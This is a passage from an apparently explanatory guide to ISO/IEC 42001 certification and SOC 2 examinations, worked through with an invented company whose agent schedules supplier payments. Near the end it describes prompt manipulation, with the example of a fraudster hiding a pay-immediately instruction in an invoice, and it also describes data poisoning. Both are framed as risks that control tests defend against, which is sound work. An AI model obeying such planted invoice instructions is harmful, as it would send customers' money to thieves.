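The third row gives a reason that somebody can check, unlike "not applicable". An auditor might still argue that the forged test emails are prepared data too, and if the engineers label and clean them for repeated use, the company should probably include the control. The company could not exclude the whole group of data controls, because the provenance of bank details is central to this risk.

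Templates often include more columns than the standard requires. Aona AI's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template* has columns for status, evidence and owner. Its sample row for logging is marked "In progress" because a customer chatbot already has logs but two internal assistants still lack them. These columns are helpful, but a planned control does not reduce risk yet. A column for the risk itself would be a better addition, because ISO/IEC specify in a note that the statement must reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them.

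The company should also number and date each version of its statement. The scope in MSECB's *SAP SE ISO 42001 Certificate* (2025) refers to version 1.5 of the software company SAP's statement, dated 10 March 2026. SAP was first certified in September 2025, so the certificate now refers to a version written after the original certification.

### Effects on people and society

ISO/IEC define an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. It starts from the people the system may affect, whereas a risk assessment starts from the company's objectives and looks for whatever might help or hinder them. The impact assessment has to consider the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse.

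The hold on changed bank details shows how a risk assessment and an impact assessment can differ. In the risk assessment the hold is a success, because it keeps money away from thieves. But a plumber who really has changed banks might wait nine extra days for $6,000 because nobody at the invented company got round to phoning, and may be unable to pay an assistant's wages. The company has still met its objective of paying the right account, so the delay might never appear in its risk register. An impact assessment should record the delay, and could lead the company to set a two-day deadline for the calls. The impact assessment should also cover misuse, such as a customer short of cash who instructs the agent to keep querying invoices to pay suppliers late.

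The risk assessment and the impact assessment overlap. Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment to cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, and it allows the organisation to use the impact assessment for that purpose.

A company that already holds ISO/IEC 27001 will probably have to write its impact assessment from scratch. *What is an AIMS?*, from the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC, lists this assessment among the features that set ISO/IEC 42001 apart from other management-system standards. ISO/IEC 42005 is a separate guide to the process. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which used a draft of that guide, lists steps that include allocating responsibilities, recording and reporting, approval, and later monitoring and review.

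The part on society can be short for an accounts-payable agent, but it shouldn't be empty. If many large customers used the same agent with the same cautious settings, small suppliers across a region might all be paid later. NIST also maps environmental impact to this part of the assessment and to the control on computing resources.

### Objectives, operation and review

Clause 6 ends with AI objectives and the planning of changes. Gierl's list of required records includes documented objectives with plans for measuring them. "Phone every supplier whose bank details change, within two working days" is easy to measure, unlike "Pay suppliers responsibly", and it deals with both the fraud and the plumber. A plan for a change, such as raising the agent's payment limit, should name the assessments the company will repeat before the change takes effect.

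Clause 7 covers the support the management system needs, including competence. The company should keep evidence that its people can do their jobs. For employees who phone suppliers, that could be a training record and their drill results, which are more informative than a certificate of attendance. The clause also covers document control, so that nobody works from an outdated version of the phone procedure.

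Clause 8 covers carrying out the processes planned in clause 6, so both clauses have headings on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. The records come from daily business: completed assessments, release approvals, held payments and notes of phone calls. Standards Australia describes the risk work as ongoing and the impact assessments as periodic, so a single assessment from the month before the certification audit would look like weak evidence.

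Clause 9 requires the company to check its own work in three ways, and each leaves a record:

- Monitoring results show how the agent and the controls are performing. The invented company might report each month how many bank details changed, how many calls its staff made and how many payments they released.
- Internal audit reports show whether the company follows its own rules and the standard. A company of 120 people may need to hire an outsider for this.
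- Management review records show what top management learned and decided. A useful set of minutes might record that managers saw the test results, rejected a request to raise the payment limit and asked for more tests.

Clause 10 covers nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, and corrective actions, which remove the cause of a failure so that it doesn't happen again. Suppose an internal auditor checks 40 released payments and finds two with no record of a phone call. Phoning those two suppliers would fix both cases but leave the cause in place. If the cause was that employees could release a payment with one click, the corrective action might be to change the software so that they must first enter the time of the call and the name of the person who answered. The record should include the failure, its cause, the action and a later check that the action worked.

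### What each organisation decides for itself

ISO/IEC 42001 has no performance threshold and no list of tasks that an agent must not perform alone. Because each organisation sets its own risk criteria, two certified companies can accept very different amounts of risk.

Suppose a competitor sells an identical agent, faces the same 50 forged requests a year and gets the same test results, but decides to accept up to two misdirected payments a year. It expects 1.5, which is within that limit, so it adds no hold and makes no phone calls. Over ten years its customers could expect about 15 misdirected payments, while the invented company's customers could expect fewer than one. Both companies could satisfy clause 6 and hold the same certificate.

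This freedom has some limits. An organisation must take account of the law and its contracts, and its AI policy must commit it to meeting the requirements that apply. If one of the competitor's customer contracts required a phone call before any change of bank details, the competitor could not skip the call just because its own criteria made it unnecessary. A manager must also approve the residual risk, so there is at least a named person who accepted the figure of 1.5.

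Leaving the thresholds open makes sense because the same standard has to work for a hospital, a bank and a maker of video games, and no single error rate would suit all three. But a reader who wants to know how much risk a certified company accepts has to ask the company for its criteria, which it has no general duty to publish.

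## How a certification body audits an AI management system

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company hires a certification body, which audits its management system in two stages and decides whether to certify it. The certification body then returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years and for a full recertification audit in the third. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for this cycle, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation body, sets out the requirements of both standards side by side in a checklist for certification bodies, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

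### Application and scope review

In its application, the invented company states the scope it wants certified, its sites, its legal obligations and the processes it outsources. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system and, if so, who the consultant was. The certification body then checks that it has competent people for the job. It can decline the application, but it has to explain why.

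ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and to identify every role the client plays. It should reject a scope limited to the invented company's headquarters, because the engineers who change the agent work in the other office. It should also ask about the support chatbot if the application describes the company only as a provider. The outside model's training can stay out of scope, but the company's risk assessment must cover its dependence on that model.

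Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold any confidential records. The invented company might not want outsiders to see its customers' payment logs. An auditor could hardly judge the payment controls without those logs, so the audit would have to wait until the two sides agreed on safe access.

The published text of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bars a certification body from selling consulting to a company it audits on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The body also may not carry out that company's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". If the invented company hires an outsider for its internal audit, it must therefore choose someone other than its certification body.

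### The auditors and their time

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work experience in IT or data protection and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

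These are modest requirements. A year of AI-related work doesn't make someone an expert in how forged emails fool an agent, but the certification body can bring in a technical expert to work under an auditor's direction. Team leaders normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after publication in 2025, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are accepted instead. The invented company can ask for background information on the auditors in advance and object to any of them.

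Audit time depends mainly on how many people take part in the AI system's life cycle. The accounting firm Sensiba gives a table of auditor days, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006, in Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. Three of its rows show the range:

| People in AI work | Days for a developer or provider | Days for a producer | Days for a client with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
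| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Suppose 40 of the invented company's 120 staff count toward the audit time: 18 engineers and product managers, 12 people in support and IT, six who phone suppliers and four managers. The company provides an agent and uses a chatbot, so it has several roles and its audit takes 11.5 auditor days, or just under six days for a team of two. If all 120 staff counted, the audit would take 16 auditor days.

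The calculation can give different results for the same company. Sensiba also allows a company to estimate from its most demanding single role, which would give 6 days if the invented company is a provider and 8.5 if it is a producer. Schellman classes a company that sells online software using someone else's AI as a provider, but such a company could also fit Sensiba's definition of a producer, which covers whoever designs, tests and deploys a product that uses AI. A company that gets two very different quotes should compare the headcounts and roles behind them.

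The certification body then adjusts the base figure. The Irish standards body NSAI considers the complexity of the AI system, the sensitivity of its use and its dependence on third parties. Each of these could add audit time for an agent that spends customers' money. The certification body can divide the days among its auditors but can't reduce the total by doing so, and it must add time if it needs to evaluate corrective actions.

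### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In Stage 1 the auditors check whether the company has designed a complete management system and is ready for a more detailed audit. They read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the Statement of Applicability, and talk to the people in charge. The certification body LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review of business context and direction with top management.

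An auditor at the invented company might trace the risk of forged bank details through its documents. The risk register should list the hold on changed accounts as a control for that risk, and the Statement of Applicability should list it too. If the register includes the hold but the statement omits it, the auditor reports an "area of concern", a problem that could become a nonconformity in Stage 2. The company then has time to fix the omission.

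ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written Stage 1 report. The certification body must review it before deciding whether to proceed to Stage 2, and must confirm that the Stage 2 auditors have the right skills. Serious gaps can postpone or cancel Stage 2, and a significant change to the management system may mean repeating some of Stage 1.

### Stage 2: what people actually do

Stage 2 tests whether the company follows its policies and procedures and whether those policies and procedures work. The auditors interview people, watch them work and examine records. At the invented company, they would want to meet the manager who approved the residual risk, an engineer who changes the agent's instructions and an employee who phones suppliers. They may learn more from watching that employee handle a held payment than from reading the phone procedure.

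The auditors can only sample the records, and with 2.4 million log entries a year, it makes more sense to pick events that matter than entries at random. If suppliers' bank details changed 300 times last year, the auditors could pick 25 changes and follow each one from the email that requested it, through the hold and the phone call, to the payment.

Even a well-chosen sample can miss a problem. If employees had skipped the call in 15 of those 300 cases, a random sample of 25 would include none of the 15 about a quarter of the time. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the company that they relied on a sample and that this introduces uncertainty.

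ISO/IEC 42001 sets no sample sizes for such checks. The Standards Council of Canada piloted AI audits before the standard came out and concluded that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already have (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). A scheme for payment agents could, for example, specify how many changed accounts an auditor must trace.

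Auditors can do some of this work remotely. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to analyse the risks first, considering the client's sector, the technology available and how well earlier remote audits went. It must document its reasons and identify the remote work in the audit report. Logs are easy to inspect over a shared screen, provided the auditor chooses which entries to open. It is harder to tell remotely whether employees normally make the phone calls or make them only because an auditor is watching.

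### A nonconformity from finding to closure

Auditors grade each nonconformity as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can together count as a major one if they show a systemic failure.

Suppose the invented company completed its impact assessment on 12 February, when its product only read invoices and suggested account codes. On 3 June it gave the agent permission to schedule payments. Clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess impacts at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, but nobody repeated the assessment. A careful auditor might notice in Stage 1 that the document never mentions payments. In this case the auditors discover it in Stage 2, when they compare the assessment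 with the release records. They write:

> The company did not repeat its AI system impact assessment before giving the agent permission to schedule payments, contrary to clause 8.4. The evidence is the impact assessment of 12 February, which covers only invoice coding; the release record of 3 June; the payment log for June to September; and an interview with the product manager.

The finding has to name a specific requirement and the evidence for the failure. The auditors discuss it with the company to check the facts, but they may not suggest a cause or a solution.

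The company could argue that the nonconformity is minor if it had reassessed every other significant change and overlooked only this one. But permission to pay is the agent's most consequential power, and for four months the company had no assessment of how that permission might affect suppliers. The case for a major nonconformity would be strong if the auditors also found that engineers had changed the underlying model twice without considering the impacts. In this example, the auditors grade it as major, and Stage 2 ends on 16 October.

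The company now has to correct the fault, find its cause and prevent a repeat. By 20 November it completes a new assessment that covers the harm late payments do to suppliers. It finds that it missed the assessment in June because the release checklist covered test results but not effects on people. The company changes its release software so that nobody can give the agent a new permission without linking an up-to-date impact assessment.

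In January an engineer tries to let the agent change payment dates, and the software blocks the request until the assessment is ready. An auditor examines the record of the blocked request and the new assessment, and the certification body closes the nonconformity. If the certification body had been unable to verify the fix within six months of the end of Stage 2 (by 16 April), it would have had to conduct another Stage 2 before recommending certification.

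For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan to fix it before issuing the certificate, and can check later whether the plan worked. The invented company could then have been certified in November with its impact assessment still out of date, and a customer would have seen the same certificate whether or not the assessment had been updated.

### The decision and the certificate

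The people who decide on certification must not have carried out the audit. They review the auditors' report and recommendation, and the company's response to any nonconformities. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal, and the certification body must give the appeal to people who took no part in the audit or the decision.

The certificate gives the company's name, the standard, the scope, the dates, the sites, the certification body and a unique code. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the version of the Statement of Applicability as well, which is why SAP's certificate refers to version 1.5. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The invented company may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not call its agent "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

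### Surveillance and recertification

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Auditors read the latest internal audit and management review, check earlier nonconformities, and look at complaints, changes and the company's use of the certificate in its marketing. They also interview the people responsible for selected controls. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, surveillance takes a third of the initial audit time and often covers only a sample of the controls, while the initial audit covers all those in scope. For the invented company, surveillance would take about four auditor days. The auditors might sample the agent's release records since the last visit and a few complaints from suppliers who say they were not paid.

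The cloud provider AWS, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification for four AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

Companies must tell the certification body about major changes to the management system or the scope of operations without delay, not wait for the yearly visit. If the invented company wanted to raise the agent's payment limit to $50,000, it should ask the certification body whether the change needs a review first. The certification body can also audit at short notice after a complaint or a change. But if the company doesn't report the change and nobody complains, the agent could work under the new limit for months before an auditor finds out.

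A recertification audit covers all the requirements again and considers how the management system has performed over the whole cycle. It may include another Stage 1 if much has changed. The company must fix any major nonconformity before the certificate expires, or it lapses. The certification body can restore the certificate within six months if the company completes the remaining work. After that, the company needs at least a new Stage 2.

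A certification body can also suspend a certificate mid-cycle, for example if the company persistently fails to meet requirements or refuses a surveillance audit. The certificate is then temporarily invalid. Suspensions usually last no more than six months, and a company that doesn't resolve the problem loses the certificate or part of its scope.

### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

Schellman (2024) became the first certification body to receive ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from a US accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), on 24 September 2024. According to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, the process ran from February to September, and ANAB watched Schellman audit real companies, starting with the contract-software firm Evisort. A-LIGN (2024) followed in October and SGS (2025) the next April.

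All three received their accreditation before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the standard to accredit its first certification body, MHM Advisory, and then moved that firm to the published version. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025 among its accreditation requirements. A certificate issued before July 2025 may therefore be based on an audit under less specific rules.

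More certification bodies have since gained accreditation. ANAB accredited DEKRA (2025) in November 2025 and DQS in February 2026. In March BSI (2026) became the first to hold accreditations from ANAB and from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies. In autumn 2026 ANAB still publicly listed four applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation, including one that had applied in March 2025.

An unaccredited certificate comes from a certification body that no recognised accreditation body has approved for that standard. The audit behind it may still have been good, and A-LIGN had already taken customers through certification before ANAB accredited it. But nobody independent has checked the certification body's competence or impartiality. Sartoretto reports that a principal at MHM Advisory warns about cheap unaccredited offers. MHM competes with the firms that make them, but the concern is reasonable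 because an unaccredited firm can skip the rules on audit time and consulting without losing any official recognition.

Certificates from audits without such oversight look like any others, according to the International Accreditation Forum, or IAF (2024). Its database of accredited certificates, IAF CertSearch, was detecting an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year across all standards. Accreditation is specific to a standard, so a certification body may be accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 but not for ISO/IEC 42001.

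The number of organisations with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to establish. ISO's survey for 2024 covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001, as GlobalSTD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows. The next edition, announced in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), counts only accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025. The IAF CertSearch database is also incomplete. According to *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, from Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, it held only about half of the world's 2.4 million management-system certificates in 2024, and DAkkS does not require certification bodies in Germany to use it.

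## How an AI service is examined under SOC 2

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant judges whether a company's controls are good enough for it to keep its promises to customers. Many of the Trust Services Criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), these objectives in a SOC 2 engagement relate to the company's commitments to customers and to how its system must work to meet them. The commitments usually come from contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice.

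The wording of a contract therefore affects what the accountant tests. If the invented company promises only to "process invoices efficiently", the accountant has little to measure its controls against. If it promises to phone the supplier before paying any changed bank account, and to do so within two working days, the accountant can look for controls that make both happen. A customer worried about forged bank details should try to get that promise into the contract, because otherwise the SOC 2 report may not cover the matter.

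### Five categories and 61 criteria

A company chooses one or more of five categories. Security covers protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage. Availability covers whether customers can use the system when the company has promised they can. Processing integrity covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Confidentiality applies to any information the company has to keep restricted, such as the prices a customer pays its suppliers, while privacy applies only to personal information, such as a person's home address.

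The availability criteria set no minimum level of performance and do not address what the system does, so an agent that is always online but often gives wrong answers could meet them.

All five categories share the common criteria, numbered CC1 to CC9. A security-only report needs nothing more, but each of the other four categories adds criteria of its own. Of the 61 criteria that Open Security Architecture counts, 33 are common criteria:

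| Series | Subject | Criteria | Evidence the invented company might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment | 5 | Job descriptions, minutes of board meetings |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 | Notices to customers about changes to the agent |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 | The risk register's entry on forged bank details |
| CC4 | Monitoring of controls | 2 | Internal audit of phone calls to suppliers |
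| CC5 | Choice and design of controls | 3 | Written policies and procedures |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 | List of the agent's credentials and permissions |
| CC7 | System operations | 5 | Alerts about unusual payments, incident records |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 | Release records for instructions and model versions |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation | 2 | Yearly review of the model supplier |

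The 17 criteria in CC1 to CC5 are the principles of COSO, a general internal control framework that many companies already use for financial reporting. The AICPA added the more technical criteria in CC6 to CC9. A company of 120 people does not need a large company's committees to satisfy CC1. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that smaller, less complex organisations may meet the governance objectives with a simpler structure.

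CC8.1 shows how criteria, controls and points of focus differ. It is a criterion requiring that a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to its systems. The invented company meets it with its own control, which requires a second engineer to test and approve every change to the agent. One point of focus under CC8.1 is having a process for testing changes before they go live, which should prompt the company and the accountant to discuss what a good test would be.

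Points of focus are optional, and management may adapt or replace them, but a company that ignores an obviously relevant one should expect the accountant to ask why. Advice on SOC 2 often confuses points of focus with requirements. For example, Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022 as introducing "new control requirements".

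### Which criteria apply to an agent

None of the common criteria mentions AI, but several apply to an agent without much stretching.

**Access (CC6.1 to CC6.3).** The points of focus under CC6.1 include identifying and authenticating both people and software before they can access protected information. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security article, warns of a blind spot when agents use human users' identities. The invented company's agent therefore needs its own identity in the payment system. If it logged in under a bookkeeper's name, nobody could tell from the log whether the agent or the bookkeeper had scheduled a payment.

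CC6.3 also refers to least privilege, which means giving each user only the access it needs, and to segregation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task among several people. The agent needs to schedule payments of up to $10,000, but it doesn't need permission to raise that limit or lift the hold on a changed bank account. Many companies review access rights every quarter, so if the invented company issues new credentials for each run, a 30-day run could begin and end between two reviews. The company should make those credentials expire when the run ends.

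**Changes (CC8.1).** This criterion covers changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. It doesn't mention prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, but adding a sentence to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour as much as new code. The company should therefore put prompts, tools, permissions and model versions through the same release process as code. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the company can't review the change beforehand, and the accountant would have to look instead at how the company manages its supplier (CC9.2) and identifies changes in technology (CC3.4).

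**Monitoring (CC7.2).** Companies must watch for anomalies that indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors. The AICPA's examples of what to detect include stolen credentials, access from outside and unauthorised actions by authorised staff. An agent that acts on a forged email and pays a thief fits none of these examples well, because it is using valid credentials within its permissions. The payment does fit the word "errors" in the criterion, so an accountant could reasonably ask whether the company has an alert for, say, a first payment to a new account soon after an emailed request.

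According to the AICPA, the processing integrity category addresses whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist". The criteria specific to this category cover data inputs, processing, outputs and storage. An email with new bank details is an input, so the accountant can ask how the company checks such emails before money is sent.

But if a company promised that 99.9% of payments would reach the right account, the accountant would test the controls meant to achieve that rate and might not measure the rate itself.

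Accountants can test behaviour more directly in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which they carry out tests that the parties have specified and report the results without giving an opinion. For example, the invented company and its largest customer could ask an accountant to send 500 forged emails to a test copy of the agent and report how many it accepted. The customer would then have to interpret the result.

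AI can also operate a control. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists control operation among the uses of AI that service auditors need to understand, along with service delivery, development, monitoring and suppliers' services. Suppose the invented company replaced the six employees who phone suppliers with a voice agent. The accountant would need evidence that the voice agent can recognise an evasive answer, which the employees' training records would no longer provide.

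### Management's description and assertion

Management writes a large part of a SOC 2 report. In QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026), a security-only report from a materials-engineering company, management's description of its digital platform takes up about 16 pages and the auditor's report about four. Management's two-page assertion comes between them, and the tests of controls come last.

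The AICPA's criteria for the description are separate from its criteria for evaluating controls (EY, *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria*, 2022). Under the description criteria, management sets out the services it provides, its main commitments, the parts of the system (infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data), the relevant controls, and what it relies on suppliers and customers to do. It must also disclose significant incidents in which controls failed or the company badly missed a commitment. A Type 2 description also covers significant changes during the period.

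A customer should be able to learn from the description what an AI service can do unsupervised. The invented company should state that its agent runs on an outside model, that it can schedule payments of up to $10,000 without approval and that a run can last 30 days. If management wrote that "a person approves payments", the accountant should object, because a person approves only payments above $10,000. A misleading description can lead to a modified opinion even if every control worked.

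Management asserts in writing that the description is accurate, that the controls were suitably designed and, for a Type 2 report, that they operated effectively. The accountant then examines the same matters independently. A CPA firm may help a client prepare for an examination, but the AICPA cautions that designing or implementing the client's information systems may threaten the firm's independence as auditor.

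### The outside model provider

The invented company's model provider is probably a subservice organisation, a supplier whose controls the company depends on to keep its promises. The agent sends customers' invoices to the model, so the company can't keep those invoices confidential unless the provider protects them too.

An appendix published by the U.S. Department of Labor (2022) describes two ways for management to deal with such a supplier in a SOC 2 report. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the accountant tests them. The supplier has to cooperate, give the accountant access and make its own written assertion. A large AI company with thousands of customers is unlikely to do that for a firm of 120 people.

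The invented company will therefore almost certainly use the carve-out method. The company's description explains what the provider does and lists the types of control it assumes the provider operates, such as restricting the provider's employees' access to invoices and announcing when a model version will be withdrawn. The accountant doesn't test those controls but does test how the company supervises the provider, for example whether somebody read the provider's own SOC 2 report this year and followed up on its exceptions.

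The provider may in turn have carved out the cloud company that runs its computers. A customer tracing an invoice through the whole system might then need three reports, which could cover different periods.

The company still bears the risk under a carve-out. Suppose the provider releases a new model version that accepts forged bank details 10% of the time, up from 3%. If the company receives 50 forged requests a year and its employees wrongly release one in 20 of those the model accepts, the expected number of misdirected payments rises to 50 × 10% × 0.05 = 0.25 a year, above the company's limit of 0.2. The provider's SOC 2 report would probably not mention this, since the provider may have made no promise about forged invoices. The company would catch the problem by retesting each new version, and that control should be included in its own report.

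A company cannot use a carve-out in the AICPA's separate examination of its whole cybersecurity programme, because management has to describe all the controls in the programme, whoever performs them.

### Controls that customers must operate

Some controls work only if customers do their part. SOC 2 reports list these as "complementary user entity controls", and the opinion assumes that customers operate them. The invented company's list might include the following:

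- The customer gives the company correct phone numbers for its suppliers and limits who can change them.
- The customer tells the company within one day when an employee who can instruct the agent leaves.
- The customer compares the agent's payments with its bank statement every week.

The phone-number item is easy to overlook. The company's employees call suppliers on the number on file, which the customer provided. If a dishonest employee at the customer replaced that number with an accomplice's, the company could make every call it promised and still pay the thief. The accountant does not visit the 40 customers to see whether they protect their phone lists, so each customer has to check its own.

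### One control, tested from start to finish

Suppose the invented company seeks a Type 2 report covering 1 July to 30 June. One of its controls under CC8.1 reads: "An engineer other than the author tests and approves every change to the agent's instructions, tools, permissions or model version before release."

The accountant can test the control in four ways. One is to ask the engineering manager how approvals work and what happens in an emergency (inquiry). People can be mistaken or evasive, so inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control worked. The accountant might therefore also watch an engineer release a change (observation), read the records of past releases (inspection), or independently repeat part of the control (re-performance).

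Re-performance gives less consistent results with AI than with ordinary software, because models can give different answers to the same input. The accountant could rerun the company's 100 forged emails on an old version of the agent, but a test that first produced three failures might now produce two or five. The company should decide beforehand how large a difference matters and keep the original answers. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, nobody can repeat the test, and the saved answers are the only evidence.

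The company's release software lists 240 changes for the year. These changes are the population, meaning every case in which the control should have operated. Before choosing a sample, the accountant checks that the list is complete. If engineers could edit the agent's instructions directly on the live system, the list would omit the changes that had skipped approval. The agent's log records which versions of the instructions and the model were in use for each action, so the accountant compares those versions with the list of releases and finds that they match.

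The Trust Services Criteria give no sample sizes, so accountants use their judgement. In this example, the accountant picks 25 changes at random, a common number for a control that operates often. For each change, the accountant checks who wrote it, who tested and approved it, what the tests found, and whether the approval came before the release.

The control worked for 24 of the 25 changes. The other was made on 14 March, after a customer complained at 10 p.m. that the agent was sending suppliers duplicate emails. The engineer on call rewrote the instructions, approved the change alone and released it. The release software allowed this in emergencies, although the company's written control had no emergency exception.

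This is an exception, and the accountant has to find out how widespread the problem is. The software stores the author and approver of every change, so the accountant compares the two names for all 240 changes and finds no other change approved by its own author. This comparison takes minutes, but reading the test results for all 240 changes would take days, which is why the accountant sampled them.

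The accountant also asks whether anything limited the harm. A second engineer had tested the new instructions at 9 a.m. the next day, and the log shows that the agent scheduled no payments overnight. The accountant concludes that the company still met CC8.1. The report gives readers the control, the test and this result:

> One of the 25 changes selected was an exception because the engineer who wrote it also approved it, and no second engineer tested it before release.

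Management may add a response, for instance that it has since removed the emergency option from the software. The accountant's opinion normally doesn't cover the response, so a customer should look in the next year's report for evidence that the fix worked.

### Four kinds of opinion

The accountant weighs all the exceptions together and gives one of four opinions:

| Opinion | Meaning | Possible case at the invented company |
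|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (also "unqualified") | The description is fair and the controls were effective in all material respects | One engineer approved one change alone |
| Qualified | The same, except for a material problem that the accountant specifies | Engineers often approved their own changes, but other controls worked |
| Adverse | Problems are both material and widespread | Staff shared passwords, released untested changes and skipped phone calls |
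| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence to give an opinion | The company deleted eight months of logs |

No fixed number of exceptions requires an accountant to issue a qualified opinion instead of an unmodified one. If five of the 25 changes had lacked a second engineer's approval and nobody had reviewed them later, the accountant would have had good reason to conclude that the company did not meet CC8.1 and to qualify the opinion. Another accountant might use a different threshold. Peer review among CPA firms is meant to catch the worst errors of judgement.

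If the company had asked for a Type 1 report as of 30 June, the accountant would have checked only how the approval control was designed and whether it was in place that day. A careful accountant might have noticed the emergency option in the software, which is a weakness in the design. But the release on 14 March would not have appeared in the report.

### The 2026 proposals

In October 2026 the AICPA published an exposure draft (a proposed text for public comment) of new Trust Services Criteria. Earlier articles that report no AICPA proposal on AI are therefore out of date. In August, before the draft was published, the security consultancy Tevora (2026) advised companies not to make major changes "based on speculation".

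*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would reorganise the criteria to make SOC 2 reports clearer. The draft would merge overlapping concepts, drop criteria no longer needed, add requirements where the AICPA sees a need for more attention, and make the wording more consistent. Companies would therefore have to match their controls to the criteria again, even where the controls stayed the same.

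The draft also adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, management of training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and risks from automated decision-making. Most of these apply directly to the invented company.

Prompt manipulation means feeding a model text that makes it act against its operator's wishes. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to pay immediately without the usual queries. The company's tests with forged emails would be suitable evidence, provided some of the emails contain hidden instructions as well as false bank details. An accountant working under the current criteria might not think to ask for those tests.

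Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. The invented company doesn't train its model, so preventing poisoning and managing training data are mostly the provider's responsibility, and the carve-out method leaves the provider's controls untested. An accountant could still ask, because of the new points of focus, what the company knows about the provider's training data. These points would matter more if the company began fine-tuning the model on old invoices, some of which might be fraudulent.

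For disclosure, the company could show that the agent states in its emails to suppliers that it is an AI system. For automated decisions, it could show why it considers $10,000 a safe limit for payments made without anyone's approval. For model monitoring, it would need regular measurements of the agent's performance in use, such as the share of payments that customers later dispute. The company's AI policy and the name of the person responsible for the agent would be obvious evidence of AI governance.

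These additions are only points of focus. If the AICPA keeps its current rule on points of focus, a company could address none of the seven and still receive an unmodified opinion, as long as its controls met the criteria. The AICPA's Amy Pawlicki said the aim was to refine the criteria "so they can adapt to rapidly evolving technologies", and points of focus are easier to revise than criteria. The additions will probably mainly affect what accountants ask. A customer who wants a firm answer on prompt manipulation would do better to get a specific commitment into the contract, which the accountant would then have to consider.

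Comments are due by 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. If the invented company starts an engagement each July, its engagement for July 2027 to June 2028 could still use the 2017 criteria, and its customers might not see a report under the new ones until the second half of 2029. That is a long wait for an AI product, so customers could reasonably ask the company to adopt them early.

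The November 2026 proposal that O'Bannon reported would update the description criteria, which date from 2018. The AICPA is treating the two drafts separately, so they may take effect on different dates. In *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*, Bramwell reports separate proposed changes to the general standards that accountants follow in attestation work. The joint certification for AI systems and agents that Bramwell reported in October is another AICPA project and does not change the SOC 2 criteria.

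The invented company can improve its next report without waiting for any of these texts. The current rules already allow it to describe the agent's permissions and the outside model in detail, make a specific promise about changed bank details, and include tests with manipulated invoices among its controls. An accountant can examine all of these under the 2017 criteria.

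## Turning the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into records an auditor can check

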